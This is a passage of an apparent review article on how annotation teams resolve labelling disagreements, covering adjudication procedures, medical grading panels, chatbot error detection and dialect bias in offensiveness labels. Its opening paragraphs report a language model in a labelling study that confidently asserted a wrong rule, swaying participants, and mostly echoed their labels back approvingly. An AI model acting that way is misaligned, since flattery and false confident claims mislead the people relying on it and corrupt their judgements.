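Across all the relation items, 24 of the 31 switches between the two labels were from "expressed" to "not expressed". Careful questioning could explain this pattern, since participants had been reading too much into the sentences, but so could a bias in the model towards "not expressed". Khadar and colleagues found that the model's output sometimes included the firm but wrong claim that a relation had to be explicit in the text, and that some participants changed their labels as a result. Such a bias raises accuracy when "not expressed" is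 usually the right answer, but would lower it if most of the sentences expressed the relation.

The share of labels that participants were very sure of also rose, from 58% to 85% across both tasks, although they switched only 6% of the sarcasm labels. In the 2018 experiment, confidence had barely changed. The model's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one participant called it "an echo chamber". A team that uses confidence ratings to choose which labels to review could therefore review fewer after such conversations, even if the labels had not improved.

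The method doesn't require coordinating several people, but it doesn't obviously reduce their working time. Participants spent about 7.7 minutes on each item, compared with roughly six in 2018.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between language models to direct experts to the parts of an annotation guide that need revision. This could save experts a lot of time, but it would miss any mistake that the models share.

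### What accuracy gains leave open

The strongest evidence that discussion leads annotators to correct labels comes from tasks with detailed official rules. In the relation task, for example, annotators may infer that a national official lives in the country but not that a city official lives in the city. An annotator who knows this rule can cite it to win the argument. Sarcasm has no such rule, yet workers in the 2018 experiment changed more of their sarcasm labels (11.4%) than their relation labels (7.6%). Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether the sarcasm changes were improvements.

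People's opinions can also change on questions that have no correct answer. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, reports that a Socratic conversation with an AI system made people's extreme views on a gun regulation more moderate. Reflective writing had less effect. If annotators' views on offensive language converged in the same way, agreement would rise, and the team might mistake that for higher quality.

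Biased guidelines can make the problem worse. Suppose the guidelines count every swear word as offensive, and three annotators discuss the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday". One of them knows the dialect it is written in and can explain what it means, but the other two can cite the guidelines. If those two win the argument, the label becomes more accurate by the team's own standard but also more biased against speakers of the dialect.

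None of these experiments tested whether discussion changes labels differently for different social groups, even though one of them used toxic comments. A team could test this by giving groups of annotators the same harmless messages in African American English and in standard English, and comparing how often they label each version offensive before and after discussion. The team would also need to vary how many annotators in each group know African American English.

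## Records of structured resolution in working projects

Experiments on discussion usually involve a few dozen items and about an hour of work. Teams that label thousands of items over several months can learn more about where their disagreements come from, but only if they record them, and few teams publish those records.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, set out a procedure for datasets that will supply reference labels. Some researchers prefer to keep disagreements in the data, but Oortwijn and colleagues argue that in this kind of dataset a disagreement usually means the team has described the task badly. The procedure has six steps:

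0. The researchers settle their research question and derive a labelling task from it.
1. They write the guidelines, ideally with the annotators. The guidelines should include an "ambiguous" option, and annotators who choose it must say what is ambiguous.
2. The annotators agree on definitions of the main concepts.
3. They label the items independently.
4. The team compares the labels.
5. The annotators identify the cause of each disagreement and resolve it accordingly.

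The last step distinguishes five causes:

| Cause | What the annotators do |
|---|---|
| Unclear task or guidelines | Clarify the definitions or amend the guidelines, or start again if they can't agree on what the task is |
| Unequal background knowledge | Return to step 2 and agree on the concept |
| One annotator labelled two similar items differently | That annotator reconsiders, and corrects the label if they now agree with the others |
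| Different interpretations of the text | Everyone gives reasons and tries to persuade the others |
| A slip | The annotator corrects it after someone points it out |

The annotators resolve disagreements themselves, under the researchers' supervision. Oortwijn and colleagues advise strongly against letting a "dictator", either a person or a majority vote, impose a label, because a forced decision hides the fault in the guidelines. If the annotators can't agree, the team should flag and report the unresolved cases.

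After a major change to the guidelines, the annotators probably have to relabel everything, including the items on which they agreed. The procedure can therefore correct shared bias in a way that ordinary adjudication can't. Suppose a dispute over one post in dialect leads a team to add a rule about dialect. When the annotators reread the other posts, they may correct the labels on harmless ones that they had all flagged. But this happens only if at least one post causes a dispute.

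Two teams of academics tried the procedure. One scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Kappa rose from about 0.65 before the discussions to 1 afterwards. Some disputes led the team to change the guidelines, for example by adding a rule that a paragraph counts as no evidence if Quine only describes other philosophers' views in it. Another dispute was over the meaning of "first philosophy", so the annotators agreed on a definition and relabelled the paragraphs containing the term.

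The other team checked articles in a history of philosophy journal for how the writers chose their sources and how sweeping their claims were. Kappa was about 0.71 before the discussions. The team attributed 62% of its disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21% to an unclear task or guidelines, 10% to unequal knowledge and 7% to slips.

Kappa was only about 0.45 on the two questions about "wide-scope" claims. The annotators hadn't defined the term in advance and discovered during the discussions that they understood it differently. They resolved the disputed cases one by one, but applying their new understanding to the answers they had agreed on might have changed some of those too. Oortwijn and colleagues say that a team in this position needs to revisit all its labels.

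The procedure continues until everyone agrees, so a final kappa of 1 doesn't show that the labels are correct. The 62% figure also depends on who gave way, because a disagreement counts as inconsistent labelling only if the annotator ends up adopting the others' label. This category could therefore include disagreements in which the annotator was right but outnumbered. The published figures don't include whose label was adopted in each dispute, so readers can't tell whether the same person repeatedly gave way.

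Teams can also sort disagreements by their consequences. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about cancer patients' records, a senior haematologist settled the annotators' disagreements and assigned each to one of five categories. The categories distinguish errors that would not alter a clinical decision from disagreements that would lead to different treatment. If only one annotator had answered a question, the haematologist checked the answer but did not assign a category, so the category counts would not show a tendency to leave questions about certain patients unanswered.

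### Expert checks during a labelling campaign

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) analysed a project in which two companies labelled 10,000 memes with 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and loaded language. Two annotators labelled each meme independently, first from its text alone and then with the image. They then discussed every label with a third person, the consolidator, and could add or delete labels. This cost an average of $2.06 per meme. Each week an expert in argumentation relabelled 100 of the finished memes and went through the errors with the team. The expert checked 1,661 memes in total.

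At the larger company, weekly agreement between the annotators' own labels and the expert's ranged from a kappa of 0.13 to 0.38. After discussion, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. Discussion may not account for all of the improvement. If each annotator overlooks different techniques, merging their two lists without discussion would also recover some of them, and the study doesn't compare the two methods.

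The annotators' agreement with each other did not correlate significantly with how well their labels matched the expert's. That supports the warning that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but the analysis covers only about 13 weeks. With so few weeks, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate one.

These errors remained after discussion:

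| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The team missed a technique that the expert found | 1,102 | 55% |
| The team marked a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 | 35% |
| The team and the expert chose different techniques for the same words | 193 | 10% |

The expert could find techniques that both annotators had missed because the weekly checks didn't depend on whether the annotators had disagreed.

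Incorrect labels tended to come in bursts involving a few techniques, then became less frequent after the expert's feedback. Missed techniques were more persistent, and the annotators overlooked loaded language, name-calling and smears throughout the campaign. Bassi and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, while missed ones may also reflect mental overload, lapses of attention or different readings of a meme. The study had no control group, so the feedback may not explain the improvement, since an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

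The reference labels also came from one expert, whose work the researchers checked only through informal reviews of a sample. If the expert applied the techniques too freely, the team would appear to miss more than it did. Bassi and colleagues released the annotators' labels, the consolidated labels and the expert's labels, so others can test this.

They also propose a way to decide how often an expert should step in. In their model, discussing *Z* errors with the team reduces its error rate from *p* to

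*p* / (1 + *bZ*)

where *b* measures how quickly annotators learn. At the paper's example value of *b* = 0.00046, discussing 100 errors reduces the error rate by about 4%. The model then chooses the interval between checks that minimises the combined cost of undetected errors and the expert's time. It gives an estimated cost 14% below that of the fixed schedule, though Bassi and colleagues warn against taking the comparison literally. The formula assumes that annotators learn equally from every kind of error, but feedback did much less to reduce missed techniques than incorrect labels.

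### Comparing batches of Setswana tweets

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. They started with 65 training tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label. On a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop between the fourth (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Overall agreement still looked excellent at 0.76.

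The most common disagreement was between negative and neutral, with 1,448 cases across all pairs of annotators, compared with 420 for positive and neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tweets, because Setswana political comment is often indirect or ironic and this pair of labels caused the most confusion from the start. Such ambiguity should affect every batch about equally, unless the later tweets were harder. The researchers found little sign that difficulty mattered, since agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and identical whether or not a language-identification program ranked Setswana as the most likely language.

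They therefore attribute the later fall to how the students worked. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped considering each tweet carefully. The students also labelled the same tweets further and further apart in time, as deadlines and end-of-semester work approached. Their speed increased most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, so speed alone doesn't explain the fall.

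| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. Abdulmumin and colleagues call the confusion between negative and neutral stable, but they also report that it intensified in the later batches. Some of the increase is due to the larger number of later tweets (2,000, compared with 1,565 early ones). The confusion clearly remained the most common disagreement, but some of the later cases could still be due to carelessness.

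Repeated labels are also ambiguous evidence of inattention. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. If an annotator used the three main labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, and the tweets came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6. An annotator who read every tweet carefully but developed a bias towards certain labels, marking 55% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, would average about 1.8. Comparing each student's label proportions from batch to batch would help distinguish such a bias from inattention.

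The kappa of 0.98 may not reflect independent judgement either. Students who reach the same tweet within a minute of each other may be sitting together. The software could hide their labels but couldn't stop them from talking. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label together in online sessions. Joint sessions could raise agreement without improving the labels. Their suggestion to repeat a few training tweets at the start of every batch would be a better check, because any change in the labels must come from the annotators.

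### Finding ambiguous cases before labelling starts

A team can also improve its guidelines before the main labelling begins. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on irony in Arabic tweets in which annotators labelled a sample of 100 with a kappa of only 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition of irony and added an "ambiguous" label. Two experts then labelled the full dataset with a kappa of 0.92. The annotators and the set of labels had also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the new definition alone.

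*In Search of Ambiguity* tested a three-stage workflow that doesn't rely on annotators disagreeing. Crowd workers received a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and searched the web for pictures that would be hard to classify, adding a short description such as "toy dog" to each. The researchers then chose some of these cases and decided on the correct labels. New workers could see these decisions as they labelled images. The experiment used 40 images and six tasks, with nine workers for each version of a task.

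One task counted wolves and foxes as dogs, because the imagined purpose was to train a system to avoid animals. Its results appear separately here:

| What the instructions included | Average accuracy, all six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes count as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Descriptions of ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% |
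| Both images and descriptions | 88.6% | 87.0% |

*In Search of Ambiguity* reports that workers labelled only 15% of the wolves, foxes and similar animals correctly when given random examples, but 74% when given descriptions of ambiguous cases. In two of the six tasks, the majority of nine workers chose wrong answers on ambiguous images. The workers shared an assumption that differed from the researchers' definition.

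The search also exposed gaps in the researchers' knowledge. They learned that "toy dog" also covers small breeds when one worker submitted a Chihuahua. Another worker submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

Accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' intentions. The workflow would expose a biased rule about swear words only if someone submitted a harmless post written in dialect as an ambiguous case and the team reconsidered the rule.

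Guidelines can also still cause disagreements after a pilot. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a team that revised its guidelines after about 50 pilot items, then collected five labels for each item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items, which the paper treats as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of disagreement. But an unclear rule usually splits annotators into two groups, as in the "Berlin" example. Even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

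### Consensus without a record

Some papers say that discussion reduced bias but do not test whether it did. *NBIAS* (Raza, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset and model for detecting biased wording in news, social media, medical notes and job advertisements. Three professionals and two students labelled a fifth of the data by hand, and experts reviewed a model's suggestions for the rest. The annotators discussed any disagreement until they reached a decision, which the paper credits with "minimizing potential bias or error".

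The paper doesn't compare labels from before and after these discussions or report how many disagreements there were. Two independent reviewers later assessed the labels with a kappa of 0.78, which measures the reviewers' agreement but doesn't show whether discussion had removed a bias. The final files list each word with its tags, and their format has no place for the original labels or the annotators' reasons.

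Reasons would have been useful, because even the paper's worked example is inconsistent. In the sentence "The overpriced product from the highly successful company was surprisingly popular", the explanation treats only "overpriced" as biased, but the accompanying table also marks "highly successful" and "surprisingly popular".

Raza and colleagues tested the trained model for bias by inserting descriptions of people into a neutral sentence. It flagged "African immigrant" as biased wording 25 times out of 30 and "European immigrant" only 10 times. They suspect the training data, which could have slanted labels or a skewed selection of texts, but the language model they started from could also be responsible. With the original labels, they could have checked whether annotators marked the two phrases differently in similar sentences, and whether discussion widened or narrowed the gap.

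### Records that help to trace a bias

Suppose a team learns that its dataset labels too many harmless dialect posts offensive. Each of these records would help it find out why:

| Record | What the team can check |
|---|---|
| First-pass and final labels | Whether the slant was there from the start or came from resolving disagreements |
| Annotator | Whether one person or group is responsible for most of it |
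| Batch and time | Whether it appeared or grew during the project |
| Guideline version | Whether it followed a change in the rules |
| Reasons | Whether annotators misunderstood the posts, followed a bad rule or held a different view |

Some of these comparisons can reveal a bias that all the annotators share. Suppose annotators flag 10% of harmless dialect posts before the team adds a rule against swear words, and 50% afterwards. If they all apply the rule identically, they may never disagree about these posts, but comparing the rates under the two versions of the guidelines would reveal the jump. If each version covers half of the posts and the log doesn't record which one was used, the team sees only an overall rate of 30% and may retrain the annotators instead of changing the rule.

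*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guidelines apply to each item as well as its label. A team could then find every post flagged under a rule about swear words, for example, and recheck only those. Wan and colleagues recommend collecting annotators' reasons, which can add detail that a rule number leaves out, so that a team can later return to the source of a disagreement. The *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, require annotators to follow a finalised version of the rules and record a justification when they resolve a routine disagreement. Disputes about core concepts go to the project lead or another expert and are recorded in a separate file of difficult issues.

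Totals are less informative than a record of each decision. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of AI agents that fix software, reports how well two reviewers agreed before adjudication on 32 of the agents' attempts. Adjudication then covered the 110 entries where they differed, changing 17 of the primary reviewer's annotations and keeping the other 85%. These totals don't show whether the primary reviewer was usually right or was favored when the answer was unclear, or whether the 17 changes went in the same direction.

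A team can still identify the dialect posts after the project ends, but it can't recover first-pass labels that nobody saved, and annotators are unlikely to remember their reasons months later.

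## Adjudication checked against experts and published evidence

Project records can show that adjudicators changed labels, but not whether the new labels were right. In medicine, specialists can partly check this by re-examining a photograph or scan, and fact-checkers can do so by comparing a claim with published guidance. But the reference label used for this check is usually another human judgement, often from the same people who gave the first-pass labels.

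### Eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of combining the grades of three retina specialists. The specialists graded the photographs independently, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

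The consensus differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113 of 1,813 photographs, grading 97 as more severe and 16 as less severe. In most of the 97, the majority had called the eye healthy. These included 58 of the 125 eyes that the consensus graded as mild. The majority vote also missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, but produced only 10 false positives.

In 80 cases, most of the specialists first judged the eye healthy, but the consensus after discussion was that disease was present. They discussed a photograph only if at least one of them had disagreed, so in these cases the majority changed its mind.

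Three ophthalmologists, who are eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in the retina, graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193, and a retina specialist assigned a likely reason to each:

| Likely reason | Ophthalmologists graded too low | Ophthalmologists graded too high |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 63 | 6 |
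| Confusion between disease and an image artefact | 6 | 33 |
| Confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage | 16 | 14 |
| Other | 29 | 26 |
| Total | 114 | 79 |

The totals show only a moderate lean towards grading too low, but separating the causes reveals two much stronger leans in opposite directions. The artefacts often came from the lens or from dust, so the same false sign could appear in many photographs. This makes artefacts a source of label bias, and the specialists recognised the pattern during their discussions.

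The discussions also revealed that some specialists, when checking for swelling near the centre of the retina, had been counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the protocol allowed. The team rechecked every photograph that might show the condition, but used the wider limit in a separate set of adjudicated photographs for tuning its model. The paper discloses this in a note, but someone who combined the two sets without reading it would mix two definitions of the condition.

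Krause and colleagues then tested whether the choice of reference labels affected how good a model appeared to be. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen eye without the disease. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

| Reference labels | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | New model |
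|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The earlier model scored slightly higher against the majority vote than against the consensus. The vote also hid much of the benefit of sharper images for detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by only about 1% when measured against the vote. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the original images and about seven in the sharper ones. A model that starts to detect these signs doesn't score higher if the same eyes are labeled healthy in the reference data.

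The team tuned the new model on 3,737 adjudicated photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and did not adjudicate the training labels. This takes much less work than adjudicating everything. But the new model also had a different design and more training data, so its higher score doesn't show how much the adjudicated labels helped.

### Whether another panel would reach the same consensus

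Krause and colleagues scored the specialists against their own consensus. A harder test is whether a different panel would reach the same consensus. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, with members reviewing the disputed photographs in turn. The remote panels' grades agreed with the in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96.

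These are weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing a healthy eye with a mild case lowers the score only slightly. In the earlier study, the majority vote and the consensus had a weighted kappa of 0.91, even though the majority had graded nearly half of the mild cases as healthy. So the five panels could still have disagreed considerably about early disease.

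Two of the remote panels used a form that covered specific signs as well as the overall grade, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. Ali and colleagues measured speed in rounds, not minutes, so the result doesn't show whether the form saved working time.

Chest X-rays produced much less agreement between panels. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels examine 1,100 images for six findings. Three radiologists from each panel read an image alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments for up to two rounds. That was enough to settle 88% of the disagreements within the panels. Agreement between the two panels, measured by alpha, depended on the finding:

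| Finding | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Most disagreements about fractures arose because some radiologists had overlooked one, and they quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture as present whenever any of the three radiologists saw one worked as well as discussion and required no extra reading. Nodules are different because radiologists who see the same faint spot may disagree about whether it is real.

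After discussion, the second panel reported 25 to 66 more positive cases than the first for every finding except fractures. Members of each panel disagreed about whether one image showed a collapsed lung, and the two panels reached opposite conclusions. A team with only one of these panels would have had consensus on most images but no sign that the panel was unusually strict or lenient.

### Sleep stages

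To diagnose sleep disorders, technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five stages. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) gave 12 overnight recordings to 36 technologists, three per recording. The technologists disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). They then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, citing a guideline rule for each decision. After each had taken a turn, 1,667 of the disputed windows (37%) were still unresolved.

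The researchers hid the technologists' names because members who were dominant or seemed more expert had swayed earlier meetings. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues describe a face-to-face session in which three technologists agreed on all 30 disputed windows they discussed, although they could call any of them irresolvable. One technologist's original labels matched the outcomes about as well as chance (kappa 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.50 and 0.63. The outlier may have misread the windows at first or given in to the others.

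These two studies don't show that meeting in person resolves more disputes, because each technologist in the remote procedure had only one turn. The first to review a window couldn't respond to the others' reasons, and if the first two still disagreed after their turns, the third couldn't produce a consensus.

Panels that mixed more and less experienced technologists had about twice the odds of disagreeing about a window. Disagreement was also more common when members worked in different places or used different filters to display the signals. All of these differences also made disputes harder to resolve. In an early meeting, changing the display settings sometimes ended a dispute without further argument. Display differences could cause disagreement in other projects too, because two annotators may follow the same guidelines but see different versions of an item.

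Disagreement was more common for patients with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease than for healthy ones, and disputes about the Parkinson's patients were more likely to persist. But there were only three patients with each condition, and each patient had a different panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the disease from the habits of the technologists who labeled those recordings.

The strongest predictor of an unresolved dispute was whether panel members cited different features of the signal, such as slow brain waves. Citing different features partly restates the disagreement, because each technologist had to cite a rule supporting their label, and different labels usually require different rules.

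Adjudication also reduced the average share of sleep labelled as rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, which doctors consider when they diagnose some disorders and judge whether treatment for sleep apnoea is working. Changes in individual recordings ranged from a fall of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The average drop suggests that technologists had initially overused the REM label by the standard of their later decisions, but with only 12 recordings and several measures to compare, it could also be due to chance. No independent test can show which sleep stage a window really belongs to, so even a reliable drop wouldn't prove that the labels had improved.

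The researchers estimated that labelling and review took each technologist three hours in total, and paid $112.50 for it. An average recording had about 860 windows, of which about 380 were disputed. If the estimate is right, a technologist spent less than nine seconds on each decision, including the time to cite a rule.

### Errors in chatbots' medical answers

Published evidence can provide a check that doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman used both published evidence and medical experts to review chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The researchers told the chatbot to insert an error in 140 of the dataset's 541 answers. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers first marked which sections of each answer contained factual errors.

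At least two annotators checked each of 1,741 sections and unanimously agreed that it made a factual claim. For 402 of these sections, the annotators disagreed about whether there was an error. They unanimously found an error in six sections and no error in the other 1,333.

Cecil and Freedman then asked the language model GPT-5 to look for errors the annotators might have missed. The model only nominated sections for review, and people made the final decisions. The sections under review came from four sources:

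| Reason for review | Sections |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| The researchers expected a planted error, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 found one | 35 |
| Annotators flagged an error and GPT-5 didn't | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Medical experts judged that 692 of the 834 sections contained an error and 120 didn't, and they disagreed about the other 22. Fact-checkers found errors in 596. At least one annotator had marked an error in 410 sections, and none had in the other 424. Adjudicating only the annotators' disagreements would therefore have missed at least 282 of the 692 sections in which the experts found errors.

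One such section told the parent of a teenager with greasy stools that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis could be the cause. GPT-5 objected that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The medical expert had seen no error at first, but after reading the objection wrote "I was initially wrong" and called it a major error.

### How much the annotators really missed

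Cecil and Freedman also compared each annotator's label with the medical expert's, giving every section equal weight. In 70.3% of the comparisons, the annotator saw no error and the expert saw one. The reverse occurred in 2.6%.

Much of this imbalance comes from how the researchers chose the sections. In the 424 sections where no annotator had marked an error, any disagreement with the expert had to be an omission by the annotators. Even if the experts found an error in every one of those, the other 410 sections would still contain the equivalent of about 162 omissions, compared with 22 cases in which an annotator marked an error and the expert didn't. That ratio is inflated too, because a section went to review if just one annotator flagged it, and if the expert confirmed the error, everyone who hadn't flagged it counted as missing it.

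The review procedure also encouraged experts to find errors. They were first told that some reviewers had noticed issues with the excerpt. Experts found an error in 65% of their initial judgements, said they needed more research in 12%, and saw no error in the rest. They then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5. If they hadn't already found an error, they had to judge the section again, assuming that the comments were correct. This raised the share with errors to 85%. Annotators commented only on sections where they had marked an error, so the experts saw no arguments for leaving a section unmarked.

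The 65% figure therefore better reflects what experts noticed themselves, although it too comes from sections chosen for suspected errors. In 35% of all initial judgements, or more than half of those that found an error, the expert thought the error would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

Some apparent omissions also reflect different instructions. Under their guidelines, annotators didn't need to check citations, while the experts' instructions listed references to non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. An annotator who passed a section with an invented reference may therefore have been following the guidelines. About a fifth of the sections that experts judged wrong had a comment about a citation.

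### Disagreement among the experts

Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections. Both found errors in 90, neither found any in 2, and they disagreed about the other 22. They agreed on 81% of the sections, barely more than the 80% expected by chance, and alpha was only 0.05.

The experts' alpha is low partly because the sections were chosen for suspected errors, so few were clearly correct. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27. Still, such low agreement makes one expert's decision weak evidence about whether a particular section contains an error. Fact-checkers had to find a source, but they didn't agree reliably either. They agreed on 67% of sections, with an alpha of about 0.15.

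In one dispute, a chatbot answered that Rocky Mountain spotted fever could cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers, and an annotator marked this as an error. The medical expert considered the claim correct, but the fact-checker found no evidence for it and classed it as a fabrication. The procedure permits that decision, but failing to find a source is weaker evidence against a claim than finding one that contradicts it.

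Adjudicators can also agree on the label while disagreeing about the facts. Another answer put the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis at typically 200–300% of the usual amount. GPT-5 flagged this as an overstatement, and the fact-checker found hospital guidance that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than other teenagers. The medical expert thought that many children did need two to three times the usual amount. Both adjudicators still labelled the section as containing an error, because it had other mistakes. The final label doesn't show their disagreement about the calories, but readers can find it in the adjudicators' comments, which Cecil and Freedman released.

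### Language models as a source of possible errors

GPT-5's apparent accuracy at finding errors depended heavily on the reference labels. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which the annotators had agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. When they added the medical experts' decisions, 90% did.

GPT-5 found 71% of the errors in the expert-reviewed standard, while individual annotators found 21%. This comparison favours GPT-5, because its own flags helped determine which sections the experts reviewed. As a check, the researchers ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times each without sending any new flags to the experts. GPT-5 typically found 67% of the errors and Gemini 59%, so the advantage over individual annotators doesn't depend on the original run.

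GPT-5 also missed errors, passing 173 of the sections in which experts found one, including some that annotators had caught. Using both GPT-5 and annotators therefore finds more errors than using either alone, but still misses those that both overlook. The 35 sections with suspected planted errors were reviewed only because the researchers had a separate reason to check them.

Medical professionals found 12% of the errors in the sections they checked, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers, so hiring professionals for the first pass wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The groups labelled different sections, so this isn't a fair ranking. But the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.

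Most answers with at least three sections and a perfect average accuracy rating contained at least one section labelled as an error, so overall ratings were not a good substitute for checking each section.

Cecil and Freedman then tried the same approach on MedExpert, a dataset of chatbots' answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections the original annotators had left unmarked, and medical experts found errors in 51 of them (78%). Some errors were minor or outside the dataset's focus on clinical harm, such as how to classify a cheese in advice on eating during pregnancy. Others could matter to a patient, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

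The experts also reviewed 59 sections that the original annotators had marked as errors and GPT-5 had passed. They upheld only 32 of the error labels, so the comparison revealed possible false alarms as well as omissions. Most of MedExpert has labels from only one annotator, so there were few disagreements between annotators to review.

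## What individual labels show about social bias

Nobody can check whether a joke is offensive the way a doctor can recheck a scan, so researchers usually look for bias in such judgements by comparing annotators' individual labels before combining them. If one group of annotators consistently answers differently from another, the difference will be visible in the individual labels even when it isn't in the final ones.

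### Dialect and offensiveness

Much of this research builds on the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, though that study's best-known figures come from final labels. Besides the correlation with the "offensive" label described earlier, the researchers found a correlation of 0.35 between African American English and the "abusive" label in a second dataset, which has 99,996 tweets. They calculated both correlations using only the text of each tweet and its final label. Such correlations can show that labels are skewed against a dialect, but not whether all the annotators contributed to the skew or only a few did.

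Their experiment with dialect information used new individual labels. It also included a third group of workers, whom the researchers prompted to consider the writer's likely race. For the tweets in African American English, the answers were:

| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

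These are the shares of workers' answers that were "yes", though workers could also answer "maybe". Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the prompt about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves.

This design can detect a bias that all annotators share because it varies what they know instead of who they are. About 75% of the workers were white. Even if all the workers had misread the dialect in the same way, and so never disagreed, their ratings could still have changed when they learned which dialect it was.

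### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English without swearing, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including those on a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

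Beliefs strongly predicted how racist people found the anti-Black posts:

| Annotator's belief or politics | Correlation with rating the posts racist |
|---|---|
| Hate speech harms people | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free from restriction | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Squaring the last correlation gives 0.33, so scores on the racist beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation between annotators. Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated these posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly on how racist the posts were.

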